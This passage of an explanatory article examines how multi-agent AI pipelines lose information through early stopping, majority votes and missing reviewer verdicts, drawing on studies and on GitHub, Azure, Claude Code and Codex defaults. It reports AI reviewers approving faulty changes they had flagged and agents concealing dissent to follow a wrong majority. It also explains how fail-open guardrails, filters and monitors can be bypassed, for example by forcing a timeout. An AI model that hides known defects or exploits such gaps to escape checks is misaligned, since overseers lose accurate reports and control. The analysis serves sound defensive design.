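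Shrivastava also tested a rule that stopped only when the critic approved. It saved nothing, because the loops ran for all six rounds. The distance-based rule must therefore have stopped many loops while the critic still had objections. A draft may stop changing because the remaining objections are trivial or because the writer isn't acting on them. A pipeline that uses a distance-based rule should keep the critic's last objections with the final draft.

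### Does more time make a check better?

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on checking. Three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models reviewed the same 90 changes to Django, a widely used web framework, at three effort settings that control how much work a model does before it answers. All the changes had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels.

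| Model | Effort | Wrong changes accepted (of 55) | Correct changes rejected (of 35) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Low | 37 | 2 | 22 seconds |
| Opus | Medium | 26 | 2 | 39 seconds |
| Opus | High | 25 | 2 | 49 seconds |
| Sonnet | Low | 36 | 2 | 17 seconds |
| Sonnet | Medium | 33 | 3 | 19 seconds |
| Sonnet | High | 27 | 3 | 30 seconds |
| Haiku | Low | 43 | 2 | 19 seconds |
| Haiku | Medium | 35 | 7 | 28 seconds |
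| Haiku | High | 28 | 4 | 59 seconds |

Every model caught more wrong changes at higher effort. For Opus, nearly all of the gain came from the first 17 extra seconds, at a cost of about 41 cents for each additional wrong change caught. It caught only one more at high effort than at medium. In some reviews the model skipped its reasoning, and it approved the change every time.

The labels are the main weakness. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter test checked for behaviour that the bug report may not have required, so accepting them may have been reasonable. Without those 32, all three models still accepted fewer wrong changes at high effort than at low effort, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. Two of the three researchers also work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses an AI reviewer to check every code change.

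Reviewers sometimes noticed a defect and approved the change anyway. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, 111 described the defect that made it wrong. An orchestrator that keeps only the verdicts would lose those warnings even if it let every reviewer finish.

In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) found a similar weakness in quick approvals by a small model they trained to judge whether a document supports a claim. The model was most accurate when its reasoning was of medium length. With very short reasoning it approved claims too readily, often because the claim and the document shared words, and with very long reasoning it was too cautious. Harder claims also lead to longer reasoning, so length may not have caused the errors.

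More work doesn't improve every kind of check. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a model looked for facts missing from clinical notes. It detected 31.2% of the omissions with no reasoning and 25.0% at medium reasoning effort, with the same rate of false alarms. The test used only 38 pairs of notes, but it showed no benefit from reasoning. Asking reviewers to do more can also increase false alarms. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) estimated that reviewers who must also explain and repair each fault would wrongly flag about two more correct programs in every 100 submissions.

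A better method can matter more than extra time. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) compared tools that list possible security flaws for a person to inspect. Reading three findings per function from the best tool uncovered 72% of the flaws, more than reading all the findings from any other tool did.

### Why a quick approval is weaker than a quick answer

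The results on answering questions don't apply to checking. A model that gets lost in a mathematics problem usually takes a long time to produce any answer, so it tends not to finish first. But a reviewer can approve at any moment because it hasn't found a problem yet.

Suppose three independent copies of a reviewer check a faulty change, and each has a 50% chance of finding the fault. A copy that finds nothing approves the change after three minutes, while a copy that finds the fault takes another two minutes to confirm it. If the orchestrator acts on the first verdict, it blocks the change only when all three copies find the fault, which happens 12.5% of the time. If it waits for all three verdicts and blocks the change when any copy confirms a fault, it blocks the change 87.5% of the time. The difference would be smaller if the copies tended to miss the same faults, but the first verdict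 would still be less reliable.

A quick rejection is easier to check than a quick approval, because the reviewer can back it with evidence. In the study by Shen and colleagues, 216 of the 232 rejections included either a specific input that produced the wrong result or a command and its output. An orchestrator can rerun such a test in seconds. An approval has no equivalent test to rerun, so its value depends on what the reviewer examined.

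Neither Shen and colleagues nor Rao and colleagues raced identical reviewers and kept the first verdict, so the size of the loss in practice is unknown. Developers could measure it on jobs where every reviewer finishes, by comparing the first verdict's accuracy with that of the later ones. They should count approvals and rejections separately, since an overall average could hide a high error rate among quick approvals.

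## What is lost when a vote stops as soon as a majority agrees?

Waiting for a majority is usually safer than taking the first answer, but the orchestrator may still cancel agents that haven't voted because their votes can't, or probably won't, change the result.

### Exact and predicted stopping

In exact stopping, the vote ends once no combination of remaining votes could change the winner. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EMS*, give the condition for *N* agents, of which *t* have voted. If the leading answer has *m*₁ votes and the runner-up has *m*₂, the orchestrator can stop when

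*m*₁ > *m*₂ + (*N* − *t*).

The right-hand side is the runner-up's total if every remaining agent votes for it. With nine agents, five matching votes are enough, because 5 > 0 + 4. Four can be enough if the other votes are split among different answers. If seven of the nine agents have voted and the counts are 4, 1, 1 and 1, the leading answer can't be overtaken, because 4 > 1 + 2.

In predicted stopping, the vote ends once the remaining votes are unlikely to change the winner. This can save more work, but it relies on assumptions about how agents answer. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) describes two such rules for repeated answers from one model. The ASC rule estimates the probability that the model really does give the leading answer more often than the runner-up. If the first *n* answers all match, the estimate is 1 − (1/2)^(*n* + 1), which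 passes 95% after four answers. However, a 95% threshold doesn't necessarily keep the error rate below 5%. The other rule, PPR-1v1, does guarantee a limit on the error rate, but with two possible answers and a 5% limit, it needs eight matching answers instead of four.

Guarantees can require even more answers. A rule in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) needs at least 53 unanimous answers for a 5% limit, so with a budget of 20 answers per question, it never stops early.

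*MARS* (2026) applies predicted stopping to runs still in progress. At set checkpoints, the system asks each running copy for its current answer and estimates how likely the copy is to change it. It stops all the copies when the leading answer's margin is larger than the swing it expects from such changes. It learns how often copies change their answers by first letting 16 runs of the same question finish.

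These guarantees concern which answer would win the vote, and that answer may be wrong. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that if a model's most common answer is wrong, the rule will select that answer as confidently as it would a correct one. The rule can also decline to answer when the vote is too close to settle within the budget. On a set of school mathematics problems, it used 22.3% fewer answers than a fixed sample of eight but declined 18.8% of the questions. A system can respond to these close disagreements by passing the declined questions to a person or a different model.

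### Exact stopping in practice

EMS, the system by Liu, Yao and colleagues, uses exact stopping with nine language models from seven companies. It ranks the models by how often each agreed with the final answer on similar past questions. It asks the top five at once, then adds one model at a time until the formula allows it to stop.

On five sets of questions, EMS was right 87.01% of the time on average, the same as a full vote of all nine models. It used 5.84 models per question and 44% fewer tokens. Five models were enough for 90.1% of the school mathematics problems but only 33.3% of a set of graduate-level science questions, so EMS used more models on questions where they disagreed.

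Liu and colleagues also list seven science questions, out of 198, on which stopping early gave a wrong answer that the full vote would have corrected. Under the formula, this can't happen if both counts use the same votes, so the votes probably differed, perhaps because a model gave a different answer when asked again.

If a vote is only meant to choose an answer, exact stopping loses nothing. But the cancelled agents might also have produced information that a tally doesn't use.

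### What the tally leaves out

The database migration was a case of exact stopping, since C would have been outvoted anyway (2 > 0 + 1). Part of the fault therefore lies in the voting rule, which gave a test on real customer data no more weight than a quick reading of the script. Stopping early also prevented C from raising an objection that might have made someone look at the migration again.

Early stopping also leaves a misleading record. Suppose the first five of nine agents agree and the orchestrator cancels the other four. The record shows five votes to none, but the full result could have been anything from 9–0 to 5–4. A person deciding whether to trust the answer would probably want to know the full result, as would a developer who later wants to find out which kinds of task divide the agents.

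The missing votes can affect later decisions too. EMS has no correct answers to compare against, so it ranks models by whether they agreed with the winning answer. A model that was right when the majority was wrong moves down the ranking. EMS then queries that model later in the order or not at all, and it updates a model's record only when that model is queried. Over time, the first five models queried could become the ones that agree most with one another, including on shared mistakes. Randomly rechecking some votes, as BOINC does, would show whether this was happening if each recheck used all nine models and the answers were checked independently.

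Some systems also feed the answers from one round into the next. In those systems, cancelling an agent removes its argument from the discussion as well as its vote from the tally.

### How Aegean reaches agreement

Aegean, a system that Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, designed for this kind of discussion, tries to avoid stopping on a majority that is about to change. It works as follows:

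1. A leading agent sends the task to all the agents, and each works out an answer.
2. When a quorum has replied, the leader sends those answers and their reasoning to every agent. With three agents, a quorum is two.
3. Each agent revises its answer, and the leader again waits for a quorum.
4. If at least α of the revised answers match, that answer becomes the candidate. The default for three agents is α = 2.
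5. If the candidate keeps this support for β rounds in a row, the system returns it. The default is β = 2. If a different answer takes the lead, the count starts again.
6. Once there is enough agreement, the system cancels agents that are still running and can no longer affect the outcome.

Ruan and colleagues give an example in which three agents answer a mathematics problem with 17, 17 and 13. The correct answer is 13, and the two agents that answered 17 made an arithmetic mistake. After the agents exchange their reasoning, one of those two notices the mistake, and the answers become 13, 17 and 13. The new majority lasts another round, so the system returns 13. A system that stopped at the first majority would have returned 17.

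Within a round, once two of the three answers match, the third can't change the majority. Across rounds, Aegean relies on the prediction that an agreement that has lasted two rounds will continue. Whether it does depends on what the agents have seen. If the agent that answered 13 is also the slowest, the two that answered 17 already form a quorum, and the leader can send out their answers without the third. Unless the slow agent replies in time in a later round, the other two won't see the argument that would have corrected them, and they may confirm 17.

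This outcome wouldn't break Aegean's formal guarantee, which is that the final answer will be at least as good as the best individual answer from some majority of the agents. Two of the three agents are a majority, and their best answer was 17.

### Aegean's results and assumptions

Ruan and colleagues compared Aegean with a system that runs a fixed number of rounds and waits for every agent in each one. Aegean cut the time per question by a factor of 1.2 to 20, and its accuracy was within 2.5 percentage points of the other system's. Accuracy fell most on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, from 49.5% to 47%.

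The factor of 20 comes from a heavily loaded system, where questions queued while the comparison system worked through up to six rounds. With commercial models and a steady load, Aegean was 2.7 to 6.2 times as fast. Much of the saving came from not waiting for slower models. On one set of competition problems, the fastest of three models took 5.8 seconds per round and the slowest 370.6.

Ruan and colleagues also varied the stopping rule. On school mathematics problems, accuracy was 85% when the system accepted the first agreement (β = 1) and about 98% when the agreement had to last two rounds. Requiring three or four rounds took longer without improving accuracy. This is good evidence that a first majority can be premature, and that one more round may be enough to correct it.

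Requiring more agents to agree was less useful. When five models voted on the Olympiad problems, accuracy was about 43% whether three, four or all five had to agree. For questions like these, waiting for unanimity would only have added delay.

Aegean's guarantee assumes that an agent may stop replying but otherwise follows the protocol, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately misleads the others. It also assumes that discussion never makes an answer worse, because an agent shown several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them.

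To test the second assumption, Ruan and colleagues had a weak model, Llama 3.1-8B, exchange solutions with a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1. On competition problems, the weak model's accuracy rose from 3% to 54.4%, while the stronger model's rose only from 70% to 72%. Ruan and colleagues take this as support for the assumption, and it does show that the weak model learned a lot from the exchange. But the solutions the weak model saw were right 70% of the time, so it would have reached at least 70% if the assumption always held. It must therefore have answered some problems incorrectly even after seeing a correct solution.

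### How often the minority is right

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a majority outvotes a correct answer. Three models from different companies (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) answered 1,754 questions on science, mathematics, common sense and other subjects. Each model answered alone, took part in two rounds of debate and then voted.

The final vote split two to one on 686 questions (39.1%). The minority was right on 175 of these, or 25.5% of the splits and 10% of all questions. It was right in 47% of splits in one set of common-sense questions, but in only 14% in a set about what a pronoun refers to.

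If an orchestrator had ended each of these final votes at two matching answers, and finishing order were unrelated to the answers, the dissenting agent would have been the last to finish in a third of the splits. The orchestrator would have cancelled about 229 dissenting votes, of which about 58 were correct, and its records would have shown unanimous agreement each time. The winning answers would have been the same as in a full vote, but nobody could have told from the records that these questions deserved a second look.

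He and colleagues then tried to identify the majorities that should be overturned. Their system, Minority Sentinel, extracts 22 features from the record of each debate, such as whether the minority kept its position, whether it introduced new arguments, and how many endorsements each side received. GPT-4o supplies some of the features by rating the reasoning on both sides. A small statistical model built from decision trees then estimates the probability that the minority is right. The system overturns the majority only if this probability is above a threshold chosen to preserve at least 95% of correct majority decisions.

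| Method | Wrong majorities corrected | Other majorities overturned | Net change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the majority's answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose the minority's answer | 175 | 511 | −19.16 |
| Let GPT-4o read the debate and decide | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |

The gain is modest, because the system left 136 of the 175 correct minorities outvoted. It may also be overstated, because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each set of questions using the same questions they reported results on, and one set contained only 33 splits. With the best single threshold for all the sets, the gain was 1.08 points.

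GPT-4o corrected more wrong majorities than Minority Sentinel did, but it also overturned too many correct ones. He and colleagues attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debating models. Using another language model as a judge may therefore not be a safe way to settle a split vote.

Minority Sentinel needs the dissenting agent's arguments and a record of how the debate developed. An orchestrator that cancels the third agent once two agree would often lose this data.

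### False consensus in medical teams

Some experimental medical systems imitate a meeting of specialists, with agents playing roles such as radiologist and surgeon. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined 14,400 cases handled by six such systems. They used an automated auditor to check each discussion at set points for ten kinds of failure.

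The auditor found that an incorrect consensus had suppressed a correct minority view in 5.11% of cases. In one case, an agent playing a radiologist noticed that the fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain were enlarged. Two other agents thought they looked normal, and the summary adopted their view.

The rate was 3.75% when agents' views were first combined and about 17 to 19% in the second and third rounds. Cases that go to a second or third round are probably harder, so the increase may not mean that discussion made matters worse. But it suggests that more rounds are not a reliable remedy. In 98.42% of cases, agents repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence.

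These rates are approximate. In a validation sample, medical experts rejected about a quarter of the failures the auditor reported, and the auditor missed a few that the experts found.

Agreement on an answer can also hide disagreement about the reasons for it. In another case, three agents chose the same option but used incompatible rules for judging how far a cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The agent that wrote the summary treated the conflict as a difference in terminology. A program that counts matching answers would record three votes to none and might cancel a fourth agent that was about to point out the conflict.

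Giving one specialist more weight may not solve the problem. When two agents agreed on a reading of a pelvic scan and the agent labelled "Radiology" disagreed, the radiology agent's answer went into the summary because of its role, without any check of the image. The auditor found this kind of deference to a role in 28.76% of cases. Zhu and colleagues recommend showing doctors how the votes split, why any agents dissented and which contradictions remain, so that doctors can judge the evidence themselves.

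### Agents that withhold their dissent

An agent can also finish its work and vote with the majority while giving a different answer in private. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, built a mathematical model of when this prevents a group from correcting itself. It has three main quantities:

- *c* is the probability that an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
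- *a* is the probability that such an agent then adopts the majority's answer as its own.
- γ is the net rate at which open disagreement leads agents from wrong answers to right ones.

Suppose that nearly all the agents are wrong and only a few have the right answer. In each round, the share of agents with the right answer is multiplied by about

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ.

The correct minority grows if this is greater than 1, which means that the gain from open disagreement, (1 − *c*)γ, must exceed the loss from conformity, *ca*. This happens when *c* is below the critical rate

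*c*\* = γ / (γ + *a*).

For example, if *a* is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the critical rate is about 0.55. If agents withhold their dissent more often than that, the group can't recover from an almost unanimous mistake.

To test the model, Mansuri and colleagues gave groups of five agents a choice between two job candidates. The shared briefing favoured the weaker candidate, but the agents' private notes, taken together, favoured the stronger one. After each round, the researchers separately asked each agent for an answer that the others would not see. Across nine language models, the further a group's withholding rate was above its critical rate, the less it gained from discussion. Two other sets of tasks showed the same pattern, but a third gave no clear result.

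Mansuri and colleagues also controlled the withholding rate in four of the models. When they forced agents to state the majority's answer every time, the benefit of discussion almost disappeared. Forcing agents to state their own answers helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three already gave much the same answers in public and in private.

Agents withheld less, and groups gained more from discussion, when the instructions said that a lone correct dissent was worth more to the team than agreement. Turning off the models' step-by-step reasoning also increased the gain. Agents that reasoned withheld less, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily and tended to share only evidence that supported their own choice. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that does better alone will also do better in a group.

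Cancelling an agent before it replies affects the other agents in much the same way as withheld dissent, because they see no disagreement either way. Mansuri and colleagues didn't test cancellation, but their model suggests that it would do the most harm early in a discussion, when a wrong majority might still change.

### Agents that give in to the majority

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined the internal workings of models that had abandoned a correct answer. A typical question asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia, a church in Barcelona, is. To answer, a model has to identify Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. After the model answered correctly, three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model had to answer again.

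Models changed between 8% (Qwen3.5-4B) and 90% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their answers to the wrong one. Ni and Zou then used a technique that translates a model's internal activity into words to measure how often the original link (here, Spain) was among the 100 most prominent words, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated name. When models changed to the wrong answer, the difference was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.24 for a Gemma model and 0.22 for a larger Qwen model, but only 0.03 for Llama. So three of the four models still represented the basis of the correct answer, at least some of the time, while giving the majority's answer.

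This finding makes a unanimous vote after a discussion weaker evidence than the same vote before it, because some agents may have changed only what they say. It doesn't show that the models privately believed their original answers. Ni and Zou describe what they found as a represented premise, and they tested only short factual questions.

Ni and Zou also found that Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89% of questions when its earlier answer was hidden from it, compared with 8% when the answer was visible. A pipeline could save each agent's independent answer before discussion starts and keep it visible to that agent. This would add very little overhead and would preserve a record of disagreement even if every agent later voted the same way.

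### When only one agent has the decisive facts

In Anthropic's experiment with groups of four agents, only one agent had each decisive fact, and groups using any model except Mythos 5 usually chose the worse option. Every agent could speak and vote, so cancellation didn't cause these failures. Anthropic compares them with research on people, who often don't mention a fact that only they know, or don't press it once the group seems to agree. Waiting for every vote is therefore not enough to ensure that a group uses a decisive fact. But if the orchestrator cancels the only agent with the fact before that agent speaks, even a group that would have considered the fact can't use it.

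### Most minorities are wrong

One reasonable reply is that a minority is usually wrong, and that pipelines lack the resources to investigate every objection. In the debates that He and colleagues studied, the minority was indeed wrong in three quarters of the splits, and always siding with it would have lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points.

A general instruction to trust dissent more could also make agents easier to mislead. In another experiment, Anthropic had an agent make decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Routing accuracy stayed near 85% for Mythos 5 as the lies became more frequent, but fell to 62% for Anthropic's Sonnet models. Anthropic concludes that no single level of trust lets agents both resist an unreliable source and listen to a lone agent with good evidence.

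But a pipeline can investigate an objection without accepting it. Suppose that the minority is right in 25.5% of split votes and that a further check reliably finds the right answer. The check is then worth running if accepting a wrong answer would be more than about four times as bad as the delay and computation the check adds. If the minority is right in only 14% of splits, a wrong answer would have to be about seven times as bad. Accepting the occasional mistake may be better for a trivial question, but a few more minutes of checking would be worthwhile before a migration that could delete customers, even if the minority were right far less often.

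Some objections are also much easier to verify than others. On school mathematics problems, Minority Sentinel overturned 11 majorities and was right every time, probably because the minority could point to a specific arithmetic error. On common-sense questions, where several answers may seem plausible, it was right only three times out of five.

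## What happens when a checker is cancelled, skipped or runs out of time?

A pipeline can investigate an objection only if a checker raises it. If the pipeline cancels or skips the checker, or the checker runs out of time, there is no verdict, and a rule or default setting determines whether the action goes ahead.

### Failing open and failing closed

A check fails open if the action proceeds when the check returns no result, and fails closed if the action has to wait. Engineers use the same terms for physical equipment. An office door fails open if its electric lock releases in a power cut, while a vault that stays locked fails closed.

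Either rule works only if the pipeline detects that a verdict is missing. A reviewer can approve, object or give no verdict, but a program that runs the action whenever its list of objections is empty treats "no verdict" as approval. If reviewer C gives no verdict, recording an approval would be wrong even where failing open is the right policy, because anyone who relies on the record later needs to know that the verdict is missing.

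### What one missing reviewer costs

Suppose the online shop changes its rule so that any objection blocks the migration. Reviewers A, B and C catch a given defect with probability 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, independently of one another. The defect gets through only if all three miss it, which has probability

(1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.9) = 0.02.

| Reviewers that finish | Defects missed, out of 1,000 |
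|---|---|
| A, B and C | 20 |
| B and C | 40 |
| A and C | 50 |
| C alone | 100 |
| A and B | 200 |

Cancelling C therefore lets through ten times as many defects. C alone also catches more defects than A and B together, so a pipeline that can run only one review should wait for C, even though it is slow. If the reviewers' misses overlapped as much as possible, A and B together would miss 400 defects and all three would miss 100, so C would still catch three quarters of the defects the other two missed.

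The same numbers show why a missing answer shouldn't be recorded as an approval. Suppose one change in ten is defective and the reviewers never object to a sound one. Of 1,000 changes, A and B would both approve 900 sound ones and 20 defective ones, so about one approved change in 46 would be defective. If C also had to approve, only 2 defective changes would get through, or about one approved change in 450. Someone who reads "three approvals" when C never answered will therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of about ten.

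If C times out on a random 10% of changes and the check fails open, the pipeline misses 3.8% of defects instead of 2%. But timeouts may not be random, because C probably takes longest on large, complicated changes, which may also contain the most defects. If C timed out on half of the defective changes, the pipeline would miss 11% of them.

### Guardrails that run beside the agent

A check can also reach the right answer too late. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a guardrail is an automatic check on an agent's input, output or use of a tool. For example, a developer might have a cheap model look for misuse before an expensive model handles a request. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, which covers the JavaScript version, an input guardrail starts at the same time as the agent by default. If it detects a problem, the SDK stops the run with an error, but the agent may already have used tokens or run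 tools.

This default saves the user from waiting for the guardrail. It is safe if the agent's first steps only read data, because then only some tokens are wasted if the guardrail triggers late, but it is not safe if the agent might cancel an order in its first few seconds. A developer can set `runInParallel` to `false` to make the agent wait for the guardrail. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends this when starting the agent would be too costly or risky.

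Waiting doesn't help if no guardrail covers the dangerous step. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer, so an agent in the middle could delete a file without either kind checking the action. Developers can instead attach a guardrail to a tool, and it will run every time an agent calls that tool. But this works only for tools defined as functions in the developer's own code, not for the SDK's built-in tools for running shell commands, controlling a computer and editing files.

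Developers can also make risky actions wait for approval. The program can save the paused run and resume it later, so a slow review delays the work without losing it. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises checking each sensitive action before it runs and blocking it if the review times out or becomes unavailable. This is stricter than the default in its SDK.

### A content filter that can't finish in time

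Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, passes both the user's request and the model's reply through a filter for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The reply carries the same success code as a filtered one and differs only in including an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered".

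The default keeps applications running when the filter breaks. That is reasonable for a tool that drafts internal memos, since an employee will read each draft, but much less so for a public chatbot that people in distress may use. Microsoft advises developers to make their applications check for the error object. An application that finds one can withhold the reply, try again or send the text to a different filter. Without that check, the application will show the unfiltered reply.

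The problem may also persist. henry_coding101 (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, described getting the error every time while trying to block a Cantonese term for self-harm. One forum post doesn't show how common this is, and a faulty configuration may have caused the error. But an application that ignored the error in that situation would have no working filter.

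Settings can also remove a check without any failure. In Microsoft Foundry, a service for building agents, a developer can apply one set of controls to both models and agents. Microsoft warns that some controls still in preview take effect only for models, including the groundedness check, which looks for statements that the source material doesn't support. An agent's own controls completely replace those of its underlying model. If the model has a violence filter and the developer gives the agent controls that don't cover tool calls, nothing scans those calls for violence.

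### When GitHub cancels tests

Software teams faced these choices before they used agents, because they run automatic tests on every proposed change. The code-hosting site GitHub runs such tests through a service called GitHub Actions. A team can make a check "required", so that nobody can merge a change until the check passes.

Teams often run the same tests under several conditions, such as three versions of a programming language on two operating systems. GitHub calls the resulting set of six jobs a matrix. If one job fails, the `fail-fast` setting, which is on by default, cancels all the others that are running or queued. Some agent frameworks similarly cancel a task's siblings when it fails.

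The default saves computing time and shortens queues. It is sound for deciding whether to merge if all six must pass, because one failure is then enough to block the merge. Some developers value the saving enough that eslint-plugin-github-actions-2, a tool that checks GitHub Actions files for bad practice, can flag any job that turns `fail-fast` off.

However, the cancelled jobs might have shown whether the fault affects every version or only one. The `fail-fast` setting also works badly with flaky tests, which sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the change. One Java project turned it off for both reasons in *Stop cancelling build matrix when one build fails*. Suppose each of six jobs has a 10% chance of a spurious failure. If one fails and the other five pass, the team reruns one job, which passes 90% of the time. If `fail-fast` has cancelled the other five, the team has to rerun all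 six, and they all pass only 53% of the time.

A team can keep the other results by setting `fail-fast` to `false`. It can also set `continue-on-error` to `true` for a single job, such as a test on an experimental version, so that the job can fail without cancelling the others (GitHub, *About matrix strategies*).

Developers can turn on a separate setting, `cancel-in-progress`, which stops a test run when a newer one starts in the same group. This is usually a sound way to save work, because a required check has to pass on the latest version of a change, and a result for the previous version wouldn't count. The main risk is how developers define the groups. GitHub's *Control the concurrency of workflows and jobs* warns that if two workflows (sets of automated jobs) share a group name, one can cancel the other. A formatting check could then cancel an unrelated security scan.

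Even with `cancel-in-progress` off, a group keeps only one run waiting by default, and a newer run replaces the waiting one. A team that needs every run can set `queue` to `max`, which lets up to 100 wait. It can also vary the cancellation rule by branch. GitHub's example cancels superseded runs on ordinary development branches but lets them finish on release branches, which hold versions being prepared for users.

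### Skipped checks that count as passed

GitHub treats a cancelled check more strictly than a skipped one. Its *Troubleshooting required status checks* lists success, skipped and neutral, but not cancelled, as results that satisfy a required check.

| What happened to the required check | Effect on merging |
|---|---|
| It ran and passed | Allows it |
| It ran and failed | Blocks it |
| Somebody or something cancelled it | Blocks it, since "cancelled" isn't a successful result |
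| A condition in the workflow skipped the job | Allows it, because the job reports "Success" |
| GitHub skipped the job because an earlier job failed | May allow it |
| A filter or commit message skipped the whole workflow | Blocks it, because the check stays "Pending" |

Counting a skipped job as a success lets teams skip irrelevant tests without blocking a change. For example, a condition can skip the database tests when a change only corrects the user manual. This is sound when the condition reliably identifies changes that don't need the tests.

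The dangerous case is a job that GitHub skips because an earlier job failed. Suppose a team requires a security scan that runs after a build job, but doesn't require the build itself. If the build fails, GitHub skips the scan, and the skipped scan may satisfy the requirement even though it never examined the change. GitHub's remedy is to add the condition `always()` to the required job, so that it runs even after the earlier failure. The team could also make the build a required check, so that its failure blocks the merge.

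GitHub's *Status checks* says that a skipped job won't prevent merging even if it is required, but CircleCI, another testing service, has not adopted that rule. In 2025 it planned to match GitHub's definition by reporting skipped jobs to GitHub as successful. CircleCI's *Paused* says it postponed the change after feedback from users. CircleCI's *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* explains that it then decided not to report skipped jobs at all, because reporting them as successful could let changes bypass required checks. CircleCI's *GitHub App Integration* announced that the new policy was in force. GitHub now receives no result for a skipped CircleCI job, so a required check remains unsatisfied.

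### Two defaults in one product

Anthropic's Claude Code uses both rules. Its users can write hooks, their own checks that run at set points, such as just before the agent uses a tool. If such a hook crashes or exceeds its time limit, Claude Code by default lets the action continue to the normal permission checks, so the failure neither approves nor blocks the action. If a user mistypes the location of a script that is supposed to stop dangerous commands, the script never runs and the hook doesn't block them. A script that ends with exit code 1, which conventionally signals failure, doesn't block the command either, because blocking requires exit code 2.

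Users can make a hook fail closed by setting `onFailure` to `"block"`. To test this, they can ask Claude to run a harmless command while the hook's script is missing. Claude Code should refuse the command. The setting has no effect on hooks that decide whether the agent may finish its work. Blocking at that point makes the agent keep working, and the agent can't repair a hook that won't run, so failing closed could trap it in a loop.

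Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user, has the opposite default. In many sessions the review runs on a server, and Claude Code denies an action if the server gives no verdict on it. If the server doesn't offer reviews for that session, Claude Code sends the actions directly to the reviewing model. A substitute checker avoids the choice between failing open and failing closed, as long as the substitute works.

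OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a reviewing agent, and reports a timeout separately from a denial. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex tells the main agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. The distinction is useful because the agent should look for a safer method after a denial, but may only need to ask again after a timeout.

### Two reviewers wrongly declared unresponsive

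*Your subagent finished* (rulestack, August 2026) is one team's own account of a small case in which it lost two reviews without cancelling anything. The team started two reviewing agents, heard nothing, declared them unresponsive, reviewed the work itself and published it. Both verdicts arrived together hours later.

The first reviewer had written its verdict as ordinary text, which went into its own transcript and not to the agent that had requested the review. The second had used the messaging tool and received confirmation that its message was sent. But the system delivers such messages only when the receiving agent finishes its current turn, and that agent was in a turn that lasted hours.

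The two reviews contained two findings that the team's own review had missed, including a factual error that the team had already made public and had to correct. A longer timeout wouldn't have helped, because neither verdict could have reached the main agent during that turn. The team now tells reviewers to write their verdicts to a file, which the main agent can read at any time, and it reads a reviewer's transcript before concluding that there is no answer. When it needs a verdict before continuing, it uses a direct call that waits for the result.

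### The case for failing open

When checkers fail closed, any one of them can stop the whole pipeline. If three checkers each return a verdict 99% of the time, independently, and an action needs all three, about 30 in every 1,000 actions will be held up because a verdict is missing. If a bad update breaks one checker completely, all work stops, including an urgent repair to the checker itself. People who face repeated false blocks may also switch the check off, which would leave them with less protection than a check that occasionally fails open.

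Some delays are harmful. For example, holding a security patch because a style checker has crashed leaves a known vulnerability open. Going ahead without the result of a check like that may do as little harm as showing a Google search page without a spelling correction that arrived too late.

In the earlier example, 20 of the 920 changes that A and B approve are defective, and C would catch 18 of them. Waiting for C therefore prevents a defect about 2% of the time, so as a rough rule it is worthwhile if a defect would do more than about 50 times as much harm as the delay. That is probably true of a defect that deletes customer records, but probably not of one that shows the wrong colour on a web page.

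This calculation assumes that checks fail by accident. If an attacker can make a check time out, for example by sending it a very large file, failing open lets the attacker bypass it. Failing closed lets them stop the service instead, which is usually the better outcome when the check guards something valuable.

### Holding only what can't be undone

A pipeline can let reversible steps proceed while a check is late or missing, and hold the irreversible ones. In the migration example, the agent could keep writing the script and testing it on a copy of the data, but the pipeline would hold the deletion of live customer records until C returned a result.

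Codex works roughly this way. Routine actions run without review inside a sandbox, and the agent must ask before crossing its boundary, for instance to use a blocked network connection or edit files outside its permitted folders. OpenAI reports that most actions never need review and that the reviewer approves about 99% of those that do, so waiting for a verdict delays only a small part of the work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a similar reviewing model, meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment.

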